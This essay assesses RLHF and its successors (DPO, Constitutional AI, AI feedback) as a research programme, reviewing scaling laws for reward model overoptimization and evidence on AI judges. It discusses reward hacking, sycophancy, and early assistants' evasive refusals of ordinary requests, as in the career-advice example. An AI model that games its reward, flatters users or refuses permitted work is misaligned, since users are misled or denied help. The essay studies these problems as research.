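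None of the three candidates survives in its strict form, but a claim close to the second assumption of Leike and colleagues does. The claim is that people can judge outputs more easily than they can write or specify good ones, and that making the outputs judged to be better more likely moves a model toward what people want. AI feedback fits this core only if a model's judgments can stand in for those of the people who wrote its principles. The identity of the judge, the form of the judgment, the scoring rule, the training algorithm and the anchor all belong to the belt.

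### A published division between belt and core

Casper and colleagues classed 13 problems with RLHF as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Better methods could address a tractable problem within RLHF, but overcoming a fundamental one "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". This is close to Lakatos's distinction between a fault in the protective belt and a fault in the hard core, though they do not cite him. They admit that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. For instance, they count careless mistakes by evaluators as tractable, although nobody expects to eliminate them.

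But not all of their fundamental problems concern the core. The table groups the problems by the assumption each one challenges, though this grouping is not theirs.

| Fundamental problems in Casper and colleagues' list | What they put under pressure |
|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well; people can be misled | Learning from people's judgments |
| A reward function cannot easily represent one person's values, or a diverse society's | The single score |
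| Reward models generalize badly; optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Optimizing toward a learned score |
| Good feedback costs more; richer feedback takes more effort | The budget |
| Policies can fail in new situations even after correct rewards; optimal agents tend to seek power | Reinforcement learning in general |

Only the first row threatens the core as reconstructed above. The second and third concern assumptions that some methods in the family have already dropped. The last two would be problems for almost any method that trains on human data or uses reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues describe the item on a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular.

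Three of these problems have a later history. The first is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues discussed it mainly under evaluators' biases, which they thought developers could address by choosing and training evaluators better, but they also mentioned it under the fundamental problem that people can be misled. They were unsure how far RLHF caused it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) still treats sycophancy as a systematic product of RLHF. It blames the attempt to learn what people like, which it considers impossible to capture fully, and proposes learning what they reject instead. This argument is philosophical and does not establish the cause. If it is right, Casper and colleagues were wrong to treat sycophancy mainly as a problem that better evaluators could address, but the proposed remedy would still leave the programme's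 core unchanged. The paper recommends Constitutional AI and KTO, among other methods, and both are already forms of preference optimization.

The second is the trade-off between detailed feedback and feedback that is easy to collect. Casper and colleagues illustrate what comparisons lose with an evaluator who always recognizes that one kind of action is worth 1. Another kind is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The evaluator therefore prefers the first kind in 60% of comparisons, although the second has an average rating of 4. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that collecting cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is, produced models that people preferred and that scored higher on preference benchmarks. The trade-off remains because cardinal feedback takes more effort to collect, but developers now have some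 evidence that the effort can be worthwhile.

The third is the diverse society. Researchers have responded with pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent or mediate between different people's values instead of averaging them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of a single target but argues that certain limits should take priority over representing preferences, even though those limits would rule out many preferences people have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current methods still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even within pluralist frameworks. After three years of work, researchers have established a field but have not agreed on a solution.

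### Should preferences be the target at all?

The most direct attack on the core comes from philosophy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize a cluster of views that they call preferentist, made up of four theses:

- People's behavior is roughly that of someone maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are.
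- To align an AI system with one person is to satisfy that person's preferences.
- To align it with many people is to satisfy their combined preferences.

One of their objections is that some options can't be ranked as better, worse or equal, as a score requires. They imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. Decision theorists test for this by slightly improving one option, say by adding a little to the salary abroad. The improvement would settle the choice if the options had been equal, so if the person is still torn, the options are incommensurable.

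A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. If people split evenly between two options, it gives both the same score, so any improvement to one must give that option the higher score. The data usually don't record the difference either because, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, annotators generally have to pick one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. This forced choice can make a rational person look inconsistent.

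Another objection is that a preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Without those reasons, a model has little basis for predicting what someone would endorse in a new situation. Preferences also change over time and adapt to whatever is available. Combining them causes a further problem, because if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of demeaning remark, a model trained on their majority view will not learn to avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, since it also assumes that a reward function can represent what people want. They propose that developers align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate these standards.

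The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appears in their own paper. Annotators in RLHF usually judge qualities such as which response is more helpful or more truthful, rather than reporting what they personally want. The paper calls these judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind". The comparisons are then evidence about a standard, which a model can learn to approximate. On this reading, RLHF already aligns models with role-specific norms, and its developers have misdescribed what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward can be appropriate in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

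I find this reply persuasive as a defense of learning from judgments. But if comparisons are only evidence about helpfulness, a model that wins more of them may not have become more helpful, and showing that it has requires some other measure. The reply also doesn't justify using a single score. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that no agent designed as an optimizer can recognize incommensurable options. If the agent adds its objectives into one number, every comparison has an answer. If it instead lists the options that no other option beats on every objective, the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake both make the list, because neither is better in every respect. Replacing preferences with norms would not by itself avoid this problem, because the argument applies to optimizers wherever their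 objectives come from, and a good assistant's duties to be honest and to be kind can also conflict.

The critique also shows that it is hard to tell which methods have left the programme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count Constitutional AI as a step toward their alternative because it states its principles openly, but most accounts of preference optimization include it.

### Where does the programme end?

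Published definitions of RLHF differ. Casper and colleagues define it as requiring human feedback, a reward model and a policy optimized against that reward model, so a method without a reward model does not count as RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI feedback as an alternative to RLHF. Liu and colleagues discuss both AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions of RLHF.

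How broadly we define the programme can reverse the verdict on it. Under the narrowest definition, DPO is a rival to RLHF. If DPO matches RLHF at lower cost, that counts against RLHF, but DPO's failures do not. If both belong to one programme, DPO is the next theory in the series, and it has to predict something new for the series to be progressive. The broadest definition includes verifiable rewards, so reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 count among the programme's great successes. But when software checks a mathematical answer, nobody judges which of two answers is better. This kind of training shares only a reward and a reinforcement learning algorithm with RLHF, and both are older than the 2017 work on human preferences. A supporter who stretches the programme that far is crediting it with another programme's success. A critic can also cheat, by defining the programme so narrowly that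 every successful repair counts as abandoning it.

The most defensible definition of preference optimization is based on the training data. A method belongs if it trains a model on judgments of which outputs are better, whoever makes them and whatever algorithm uses them. This definition includes Nash methods, DPO and its reference-free variants, and excludes verifiable rewards. KTO is a borderline case because it never compares two answers. The drawback is that the programme's core becomes very thin, implying nothing about how far a policy can safely drift, whether a model can replace a human judge, or whether training needs a reward model. Any novel prediction about these has to come from what a particular method adds to the core, so RLHF, AI feedback, DPO and its variants may deserve different verdicts.

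## Did the original RLHF work predict anything new?

Researchers measure most later methods in this family against RLHF, so its record is the baseline. Three papers, from 2017, 2020 and 2022, established its reputation. They report impressive results, some of which surprised the people who ran the experiments, but they contain few predictions in Lakatos's sense. The best candidate comes from a fourth paper, on how the method fails.

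### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues used about 900 of their own comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. For their main tests, they hired contractors to make the comparisons and chose tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert.

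Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had used it in 2012 and 2014 to learn from comparisons on much simpler problems. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks and a practical amount of human feedback. They were surprised by one result from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. After 1,400 of its choices, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward might have been higher for any behavior that usually leads to a high score. Since they offered this explanation after seeing the result, the result is a discovery rather than a confirmed prediction.

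The paper also makes the general claim that people will need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns, and this has fared less well. The claim came from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. But OpenAI later built InstructGPT mostly from comparisons of its supervised models' answers.

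Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using a dataset of nearly 65,000 comparisons. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the original poster's 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explain about a third of the feedback-trained model's advantage over the one trained only to imitate.

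Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised models. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much came from paying for better data. The direction of the result was also unsurprising, because in 2019 another group had trained a summarizer on human ratings, and people preferred its output to that of a model trained on ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference. But the size of the effect was new, as was the finding that models trained on Reddit posts could summarize news articles almost as well as a model trained on news.

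Ouyang and colleagues reported the most famous result: their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

GPT-3 was a weaker opponent than the model beaten in 2020, so the hundredfold difference in size does not make this result ten times as impressive. Stiennon and colleagues had beaten a model trained for the task, whereas nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, the first step of the pipeline, was enough to beat GPT-3. InstructGPT also won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through only that first step, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

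InstructGPT also beat a method other researchers were using, which was to fine-tune models on large collections of public language tasks such as FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. But the test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, who mostly wanted text written or ideas suggested, while the public collections lean toward classification and short answers.

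The least expected finding was that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues found this by trying it out, and they had no reason from the theory of RLHF to expect it. They compared the model mainly with GPT-3, so training on demonstrations may have contributed as much to the result as training on preference comparisons.

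### Measuring a known weakness

Researchers already knew about overoptimization by 2022. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had described agents that exploited their reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had measured the effect with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

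Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know exactly how quality depends on the amount of optimization. That would take far more human judgments than they could afford, so they replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

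They optimized with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, they sampled n answers to a prompt from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting distribution of answers still differs from the original policy's, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy and n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, and at n = 30,000 an answer about potholes had a gold score of 0.55. But the gold scores form smooth curves when averaged over many prompts.

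Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score R from the original policy's average. Gao and colleagues fitted these two laws:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The first coefficient, α, describes the initial rise, and the second, β, describes the strength of overoptimization. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy.

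Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy. The gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/2β = 2. The KL divergence there is 4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), which takes an n of about 147. The height of the peak is α²/4β, or 1. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

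| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With the same two numbers, the law for reinforcement learning peaks much later, at a d of about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400 nats. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n in the real experiments. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

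Two of their other findings went against expectations. They had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner, but policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty also improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

### Which part was a prediction?

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on their own data, so a good fit to those data is not a prediction. But for best-of-n, they settled on the formula when they had sampled only up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then sampled up to 60,000 and compared the results with the curve they already had. They call this "a true advance prediction", and it is one by the standards of Lakatos or his critics. In the invented example, the prediction covers the fall in the gold score from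 0.95 to 0.66, which is most of the decline. The extrapolation is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d grows by only about 30%. They plot the predicted curves against the new data but don't quantify the error.

The law for reinforcement learning did not face the same test. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen the rest when they chose the formula. They had rejected a similar formula, with log(1 + d) in place of log d, partly because it extrapolated worse. The extrapolation therefore succeeded partly because they had chosen the formula to fit those data, much as Hall chose his law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit. The formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy. This matters because InstructGPT was made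 with reinforcement learning, and the one clean prediction concerns best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues also made a prediction about RLHF done in several rounds, with fresh comparisons in each. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances d add up, splitting a given distance into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Each extra round should therefore help, but less than the one before. They left this prediction for others to test.

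### A law or a curve fitted to a simulation?

On a favorable reading, this is progress. Before 2022, researchers knew that optimizing too hard against a reward model does damage. Afterwards, they could estimate where the damage begins, using a formula with two coefficients that changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. A programme's predictions of its own failures can count in its favor, as long as nobody else made them first.

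The objection is that the curves describe models imitating another model rather than people. The gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make similar mistakes, and a proxy may match its gold model more closely than it would match people's judgments. The setup also leaves out every case where human labelers choose badly, for instance because an answer only looks right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

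But the general pattern also appears outside the simulation. Stiennon and colleagues found the rise and fall with human judges, and Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The exact formulas have no such support, so the objection limits how far they apply, but the prediction of the general pattern was still successful.

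Lakatos would have called even the successful prediction ad hoc, because Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error and didn't derive them from anything. The prediction deserves more credit if someone can explain the law.

### Explanations and tests since 2025

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias explain the rise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They treat answers as random draws whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that a policy whose KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K cannot improve average quality by more than σ√(2K). In best-of-n sampling, for example, the best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log n nats. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues call d.

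The proof also implies that, with M comparisons, the gain can grow no faster than about √(log M), however large the KL budget. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. This is new content, because Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when they added noise to the labels. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with larger proxies. However, the prediction earns less credit because it appeared together with its test.

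Their theory does not predict the fall, because it describes the best any policy could do with the data. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for a softened version of best-of-n. The bound has one term for the reward gained and another for the reward model's error, and the best setting balances the two.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a fuller account for questions with checkable answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more. With few samples, the higher average favors right answers, but with many, the top score comes from the extremes, where wrong answers dominate. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, their formula puts the crossover near n = 260. Reducing the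 wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.2 moves it to about 270,000.

This revises the scope of the 2022 result. Yano and colleagues derive four patterns, in which accuracy rises and then falls, keeps rising, keeps falling, or falls and then rises. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and researchers have found it even in DPO. On Yano and colleagues' account, this pattern is common only because reward models often have this flaw.

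A stricter test of such theories is to measure a reward model's properties first and then predict the whole curve from them. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports an attempt at this for best-of-n, using a formula with four measured properties of the reward model and one constant set separately for each task. Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predictions were off by 2.9% on average, and in 13 cases they explained over 90% of the variation. But the paper tested n only up to 30 and used ROUGE as the standard of quality. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance, when comparing summaries from their feedback models.

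The evidence for the prediction about repeated rounds is mixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains leveled off after about three rounds, roughly as a logarithm would. However, the most robust method broke both of Gao and colleagues' assumptions. It restarted the policy from the supervised model every round, so the distances did not accumulate, and it trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, so the coefficients may well have changed. Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, worked worst, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This result doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because those policies had already overoptimized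 badly in the first round, while the formula assumes many short steps.

Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) casts doubt on predicting robustness from held-out error. The paper compares judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the immediate judge reached 961.

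That result shows how much can depend on the choice of gold standard. Raychev and colleagues' gold model also answers without reasoning, which may favor judges that do the same. A smaller check with a different model as judge was inconclusive. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

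## Did AI feedback solve a new problem or only replace the human judge?

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges because their experiment needed more judgments than they could pay for. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues made the same substitution to train an assistant. Their method, Constitutional AI, addressed two complaints about RLHF. The first was that RLHF was expensive, since it typically took tens of thousands of human labels, and a developer who changed the goal of training had to collect new ones. The second was that it could make assistants evasive. When asked for the best career path for a woman, an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons replied that it was unable to respond. Such an assistant could also keep refusing for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues attributed the evasiveness to their own labeling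 process, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

### Constitutional AI step by step

The method begins with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommends an app. A written instruction tells it to identify what is harmful about its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking. Bai and colleagues ran four such rounds on each prompt, drawing the instructions at random from 16 pairs. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

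Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still improved on the original replies. Large models did about as well when they revised their replies without writing a critique first. A longer list of principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, although it made the revisions more varied.

In the second stage, a feedback model's choices replace the human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. One of the principles guiding these choices is to prefer the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

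Crowdworkers tested the models in conversations, choosing between two models' replies at every turn. Their choices determined each model's Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The new assistant rated significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained with human feedback, without being much less helpful, and it was almost never evasive.

The comparison favored the new method, though. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an answer that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The older kind of assistant was trained on human labels collected when the instruction was only to choose the more harmless answer, so it had learned to dodge questions, which the new test penalized. Bai and colleagues did not train a model on human labels collected under the new instruction, so some of the gain may come from a better instruction, which people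 could have followed too. On a separate harm score that did not depend on this instruction, both kinds of assistant improved during training.

Written principles did make the target easier to change. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They treated this as overoptimization and rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusing answers. This seemed to help, and they didn't have to hire anyone to label the data again.

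### How the 2022 predictions turned out

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether pretrained models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs, about half of them newly written to be difficult. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned step by step, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters, trailed a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. From the trend, Bai and colleagues predicted that even larger models would be competitive with such reward models.

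This prediction was made publicly before the test, but it was not very bold, because *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had suggested six months earlier that larger models might get better at helping to evaluate their own outputs. Bai and colleagues added a benchmark and a rough estimate of how large models would have to be to match it.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used a larger pretrained model, with 175 billion parameters, to label 97,706 comparisons. It used nine variations on the idea that the better answer is the one that is best for humanity. The questions were about traits such as a desire for power, not ordinary harms such as toxic language. Even so, a reward model trained on these labels was better than an equally large one trained on human labels at identifying the less harmful answer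 in 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed. Kundu and colleagues called the result surprising, although it fit the 2022 trend.

The result supports the prediction but doesn't match it exactly. The 2022 trend concerned a model that answers multiple-choice questions directly, whereas Kundu and colleagues tested a reward model trained on such answers. Size also had a less regular effect than the trend suggested. When they kept the labels fixed and varied the size of the reward model, its ability to detect the AI traits jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters, although they had expected it to rise more steadily.

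Two checks from outside Anthropic support the general trend. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges of summaries. The smallest matched people's choices 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. People agree with one another on such pairs about 73% to 77% of the time, but the models had an easier task because Lee and colleagues used only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

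The other check is RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reprints scores from 2024. GPT-4o, simply prompted to judge, was right on 88.1% of the safety pairs, and Gemini 1.5 on 85.8%. The best trained reward model, which had only 8 billion parameters, reached 92.7%, while another of the same size scored 86.8%. General-purpose models were therefore competitive in a loose sense, but they had not overtaken the best specialists. (Not all of the specialists had learned from human labels, so this is only an approximate test.)

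Bai and colleagues also expected that developers could do without human labels for helpfulness. Kundu and colleagues trained one assistant against a reward model that was trained without such labels. The assistant improved for about 250 steps and then became evasive, which is the fault Constitutional AI was meant to fix. This doesn't refute the expectation, because none of the nine principles was about giving helpful answers. Lee and colleagues ran a better test, in which the judge assessed helpfulness directly.

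### Win rates against human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained some small PaLM 2 models on human labels and others, in the same way, on labels from the largest PaLM 2. People who hadn't supplied the training labels then ranked the models' answers. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons won by the model named first.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised model | 71% | 63% |
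| Human feedback against supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a judge of the policy's own size against supervised model | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scoring by the small judge against supervised model | 74% | 66% |

On these two tasks, the differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might work.

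On harmlessness, however, AI feedback did better than human feedback. Evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback, and 64% from the supervised model. Yet even with its best prompt, the AI judge had agreed with the human harmlessness labels only about 72% of the time. Since the policy trained on its labels still did better, the AI's label was probably more useful than the human one in some of the cases where they disagreed. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a model judge can do more than reproduce human judgments at lower cost.

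### The stronger-teacher objection

Parity with human feedback doesn't show whether the comparisons themselves improve the model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then the stronger GPT-4 to judge the comparisons. Any improvement at the second step might therefore come from using a stronger model rather than from using comparisons.

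They tested this by comparing two ways of using GPT-4. In the standard recipe, a base model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the rest. In the alternative, the same base model was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then graded both models on 805 instructions. This should have favored the standard recipe, because GPT-4 had also provided its training labels, using the same judging instructions.

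The standard recipe usually beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 did at least as well as the standard recipe for every base model that Sharma and colleagues tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A weak student mostly gives answers near the 40th percentile of quality, and a teacher gives answers near the 80th. Comparisons between the student's own answers can improve the student only toward the best answers it already gives. Few of those are as good as the teacher's, so the student gains more by copying the teacher.

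The objection challenges the hard core reconstructed earlier, which relies on judging being easier than producing. That is often true for people, but comparing answers may be no easier for a model that can already write a good one. The comparison can also take more compute, because the model has to read both answers. Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people asked to write thousands of demonstrations may write mediocre ones.

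A small model can deteriorate when it trains without a stronger teacher. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat Constitutional AI with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%, but the model also showed signs of collapse, a breakdown that can follow when a model trains on its own flawed text. The paper suggests having a more advanced model check the revisions, which would bring back the stronger teacher.

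### Replies to the objection

The objection applies less to Constitutional AI than to the open recipes, because Anthropic did not use a stronger company's model as judge. The experiments by Lee and colleagues are more direct evidence against it, since they had no stronger teacher. Their small model improved on summaries with a judge of its own size, and on helpful dialogue the judge and the starting policy were the same model. The summary result is the weaker of the two, since the supervised model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and people preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those 79% of the time. The judge could easily have applied a higher standard than those writers met.

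*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that a more capable model does not always give much better feedback. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further and removed strong models altogether. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers from weaker, older models. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO instead, to train it to prefer the better answer to the worse one in the same pairs, raised the average to 64.5.

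Geng and colleagues proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. They tested this by counting bold headings. Their starting model averaged 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, because the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1.

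This comes close to a novel fact. The hypothesis predicted an increase where imitation would produce a decrease, and it contradicted the common view that training data must be better than the model. The hypothesis deserves somewhat less credit because a pilot experiment prompted it and the prediction appeared together with its test. The headings also show how far a policy can overshoot when the comparisons point in one direction.

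But the credit belongs to comparisons in general more than to AI feedback. Tülu 3's developers paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to choose among answers from strong models. Geng and colleagues replaced both the judge and the strong models. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always preferred the larger model's. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's on 11 benchmarks. This answers Sharma and colleagues by showing that comparisons can help where imitation hurts. It also suggests that a careful AI judge added very little, at least in this recipe.

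### Constitutions and rubrics since 2025

Anthropic still trains its models with a written constitution. The 2022 principles were short, and Bai and colleagues chose them in what they called a fairly ad hoc way. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that on January 21, 2026, the company released a new version that relies less on rigid rules and more on general principles. According to Anthropic, its Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the ranking developed directly from the 2022 comparisons.

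The new constitution explains the reasons for its principles, on the theory that a model that understands them will cope better with new situations. Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of document, and the closest earlier evidence is mixed. Kundu and colleagues found that their short constitution produced an assistant nearly as harmless as one trained on specific rules, but the specific rules gave finer control over particular harms. They also raised a risk that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) highlights. A model has to interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, and developers may not notice which perspectives it has absorbed until they deploy it.

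How large a model must be to judge by such a vague principle also seems to depend on the procedure. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produced useful labels from the principle "best for humanity". It first wrote its own answer, then criticized the two candidate answers by comparing them with its own. Outside Anthropic, the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

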